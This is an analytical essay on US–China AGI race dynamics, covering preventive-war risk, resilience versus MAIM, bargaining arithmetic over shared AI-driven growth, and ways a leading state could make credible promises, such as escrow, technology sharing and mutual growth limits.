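The risk of war is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets AGI first, according to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter that quotes RAND's study at length. Slow adoption reduces the risk because a country that is behind can expect to catch up. A government's beliefs about growth and diffusion could thus affect the chance of war even if they were wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that a rival might attack because it feared an AI-enabled first strike that was technically impossible.

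Clark observes that telling governments how powerful AI might become could therefore make them more willing to attack. But a government that found out late could panic. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which states guess at one another's abilities. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but governments that expect a decisive advantage have good reason to keep their progress secret.

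Another response is to make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage makes the race dangerous. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient, and compares this with the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country spread its computing across many protected sites, any one attack would do less damage, so a rival would gain less by striking first.

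This advice conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and might even prefer imperfect cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. Resilience would make rivals less tempted to attack, but it would also remove a possible restraint on the leader. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of relying on threats of preventive attack.

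### Why rivals might prefer a deal

The same growth that could frighten a rival could also make both countries much richer. Suppose two countries each produce 50 units today, and AI will raise their combined output to 1,000. If they fight over it, the winner ends up with 900 and the loser with 10. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would get 722 on average, and its opponent 188. These add up to 910, so if both cared only about averages, their only incentive to make a deal would be the 90 units that fighting would destroy.

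People usually value extra wealth less as they become richer. If each country valued every doubling of its output equally, the stronger one would prefer a guaranteed 370 units to the gamble of war, and the weaker one would prefer a guaranteed 25. These add up to 395, so the two could divide the remaining 605 however they liked and both still be better off than if they fought. A rising state would also have to promise much less to keep the peace.

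This argument is weaker for governments that care mainly about rank or security. A leader who wants to be first gains nothing from being rich in second place, and one who fears conquest may see a rival's extra wealth as a threat. Even so, Delaney thinks the United States could achieve most of its aims in a world where China also survived as a great power. Trying to crush China could reduce US trade, divert resources from US growth and expose US cities to attack by any Chinese nuclear weapons that survived.

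Neither country can be sure that it would lead, since the United States has more AI chips and China has more factories and electricity. If each had an even chance of winning the fight over the 1,000 units, each would prefer a guaranteed 95 units to fighting. An agreement to share would then work like insurance. It would have to come early, because a country that already knows it will win has less reason to agree. It would also fail if both sides were overconfident. In 1904, the chances of victory that Russia and Japan gave themselves added up to more than 100 per cent.

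Shared dangers give rivals another reason to cooperate. Fearon expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which would threaten both the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that cooperation becomes possible when the players count accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control. In another RAND model, the incentives favour acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of those risks, which requires each government both to worry about them and to know that the other does too.

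### Which promises could a leader keep?

Even a generous offer might not persuade a rival that expected to become helpless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that has become far more powerful, and a government's intentions may change because new people take office or because power changes those who hold it.

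If states expected a fast change in rank, many familiar ways of showing good faith would fail. A leader could spend money on a peaceful gesture, but an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate. Public promises put a country's reputation at risk, but voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other states might by then be too weak to punish the country themselves.

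A promise to share money later is the clearest case. In the two-year example, the rising state gains 0.5 next year by breaking its promise, so it would have to put more than 0.5 at stake to make the promise believable. But it has already given away all of this year's prize and has nothing left to pledge. Patell and Guest suggest an escrow, a fund that the United States would get back only if it kept its promise. A fund of $1 trillion would equal about 3 per cent of American GDP today, but only 0.003 per cent if GDP then doubled ten times.

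Shares in the leading country's AI companies would hold their value better, because they would grow with the economy without that country having to give anything more. But its government could still seize the shares or tax away the income. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so Chinese leaders would know that assets abroad are not always safe. Owning shares is a better safeguard between countries that expect to stay on good terms than between likely enemies.

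Sharing the technology could be more credible, depending on how the leader does it. A leader that rents out AI from its own data centres can cut off access at any time, but it cannot easily take back a model that already runs on another country's chips, and it would find it even harder to take back factories that the model helped to build. Mueller includes technology-sharing among the rewards that could make a rival less inclined to attack. In the example, the declining state would have no reason to start a war if sharing kept its chance of winning at 0.6 or above, whatever the leader later intended.

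But such a transfer works by giving up part of the lead. The giver would worry about relative gains and might fear that the receiver would overtake it. Sharing in small steps, with each side providing something the other lacked, would limit the loss if one of them cheated. For example, the United States could trade computing power for Chinese machinery, but each country would have to believe that the trade left it safer than racing ahead alone.

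A promise not to attack, by contrast, lets the leader keep its lead. Patell and Guest consider making such a promise unbreakable by building AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country's sovereignty. Developers could write this rule into the documents that describe how their models should behave, which would be useful evidence of good intentions, but nobody can yet make AI obey such rules reliably. Rivals would also need to know that there was no secret model without the rule, and that the AI would not help build a successor without it. Even an obedient model could invent something that the government's soldiers then used as a weapon.

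If two countries agreed to limit how fast they expanded their AI and industry, they would avoid some of these problems because the shift itself would be slower. Neither would have to trust the other with overwhelming power. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. But both countries would give up a lot of growth. If an economy were about to start doubling every year, a one-year delay would leave it half as large as it would otherwise have been.

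Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. The main difficulty with one is checking that the other side complies. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would use common standards, such as distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable.

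An agreement that limited the growth of heavy industry would be easier to verify than one that limited algorithms, because satellites can photograph new power stations, steelworks and large data centres, and a country could not double its electricity supply in secret. But the agreement would not stop a country from preparing better AI and robots for the day it ended, so the limits might only postpone the change in rank and make it faster when it came.

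However, promises do not have to remove all of a rival's fear. Patell and Guest point out that other countries may doubt that the United States will gain overwhelming power or would use it against them, and may expect to catch up eventually. In the example, the declining state attacks if it thinks the shift is certain but not if it puts the chance below one in three. A leading country that could not prove its good intentions might still prevent a war by sharing some technology, accepting some inspections and growing a little more slowly.
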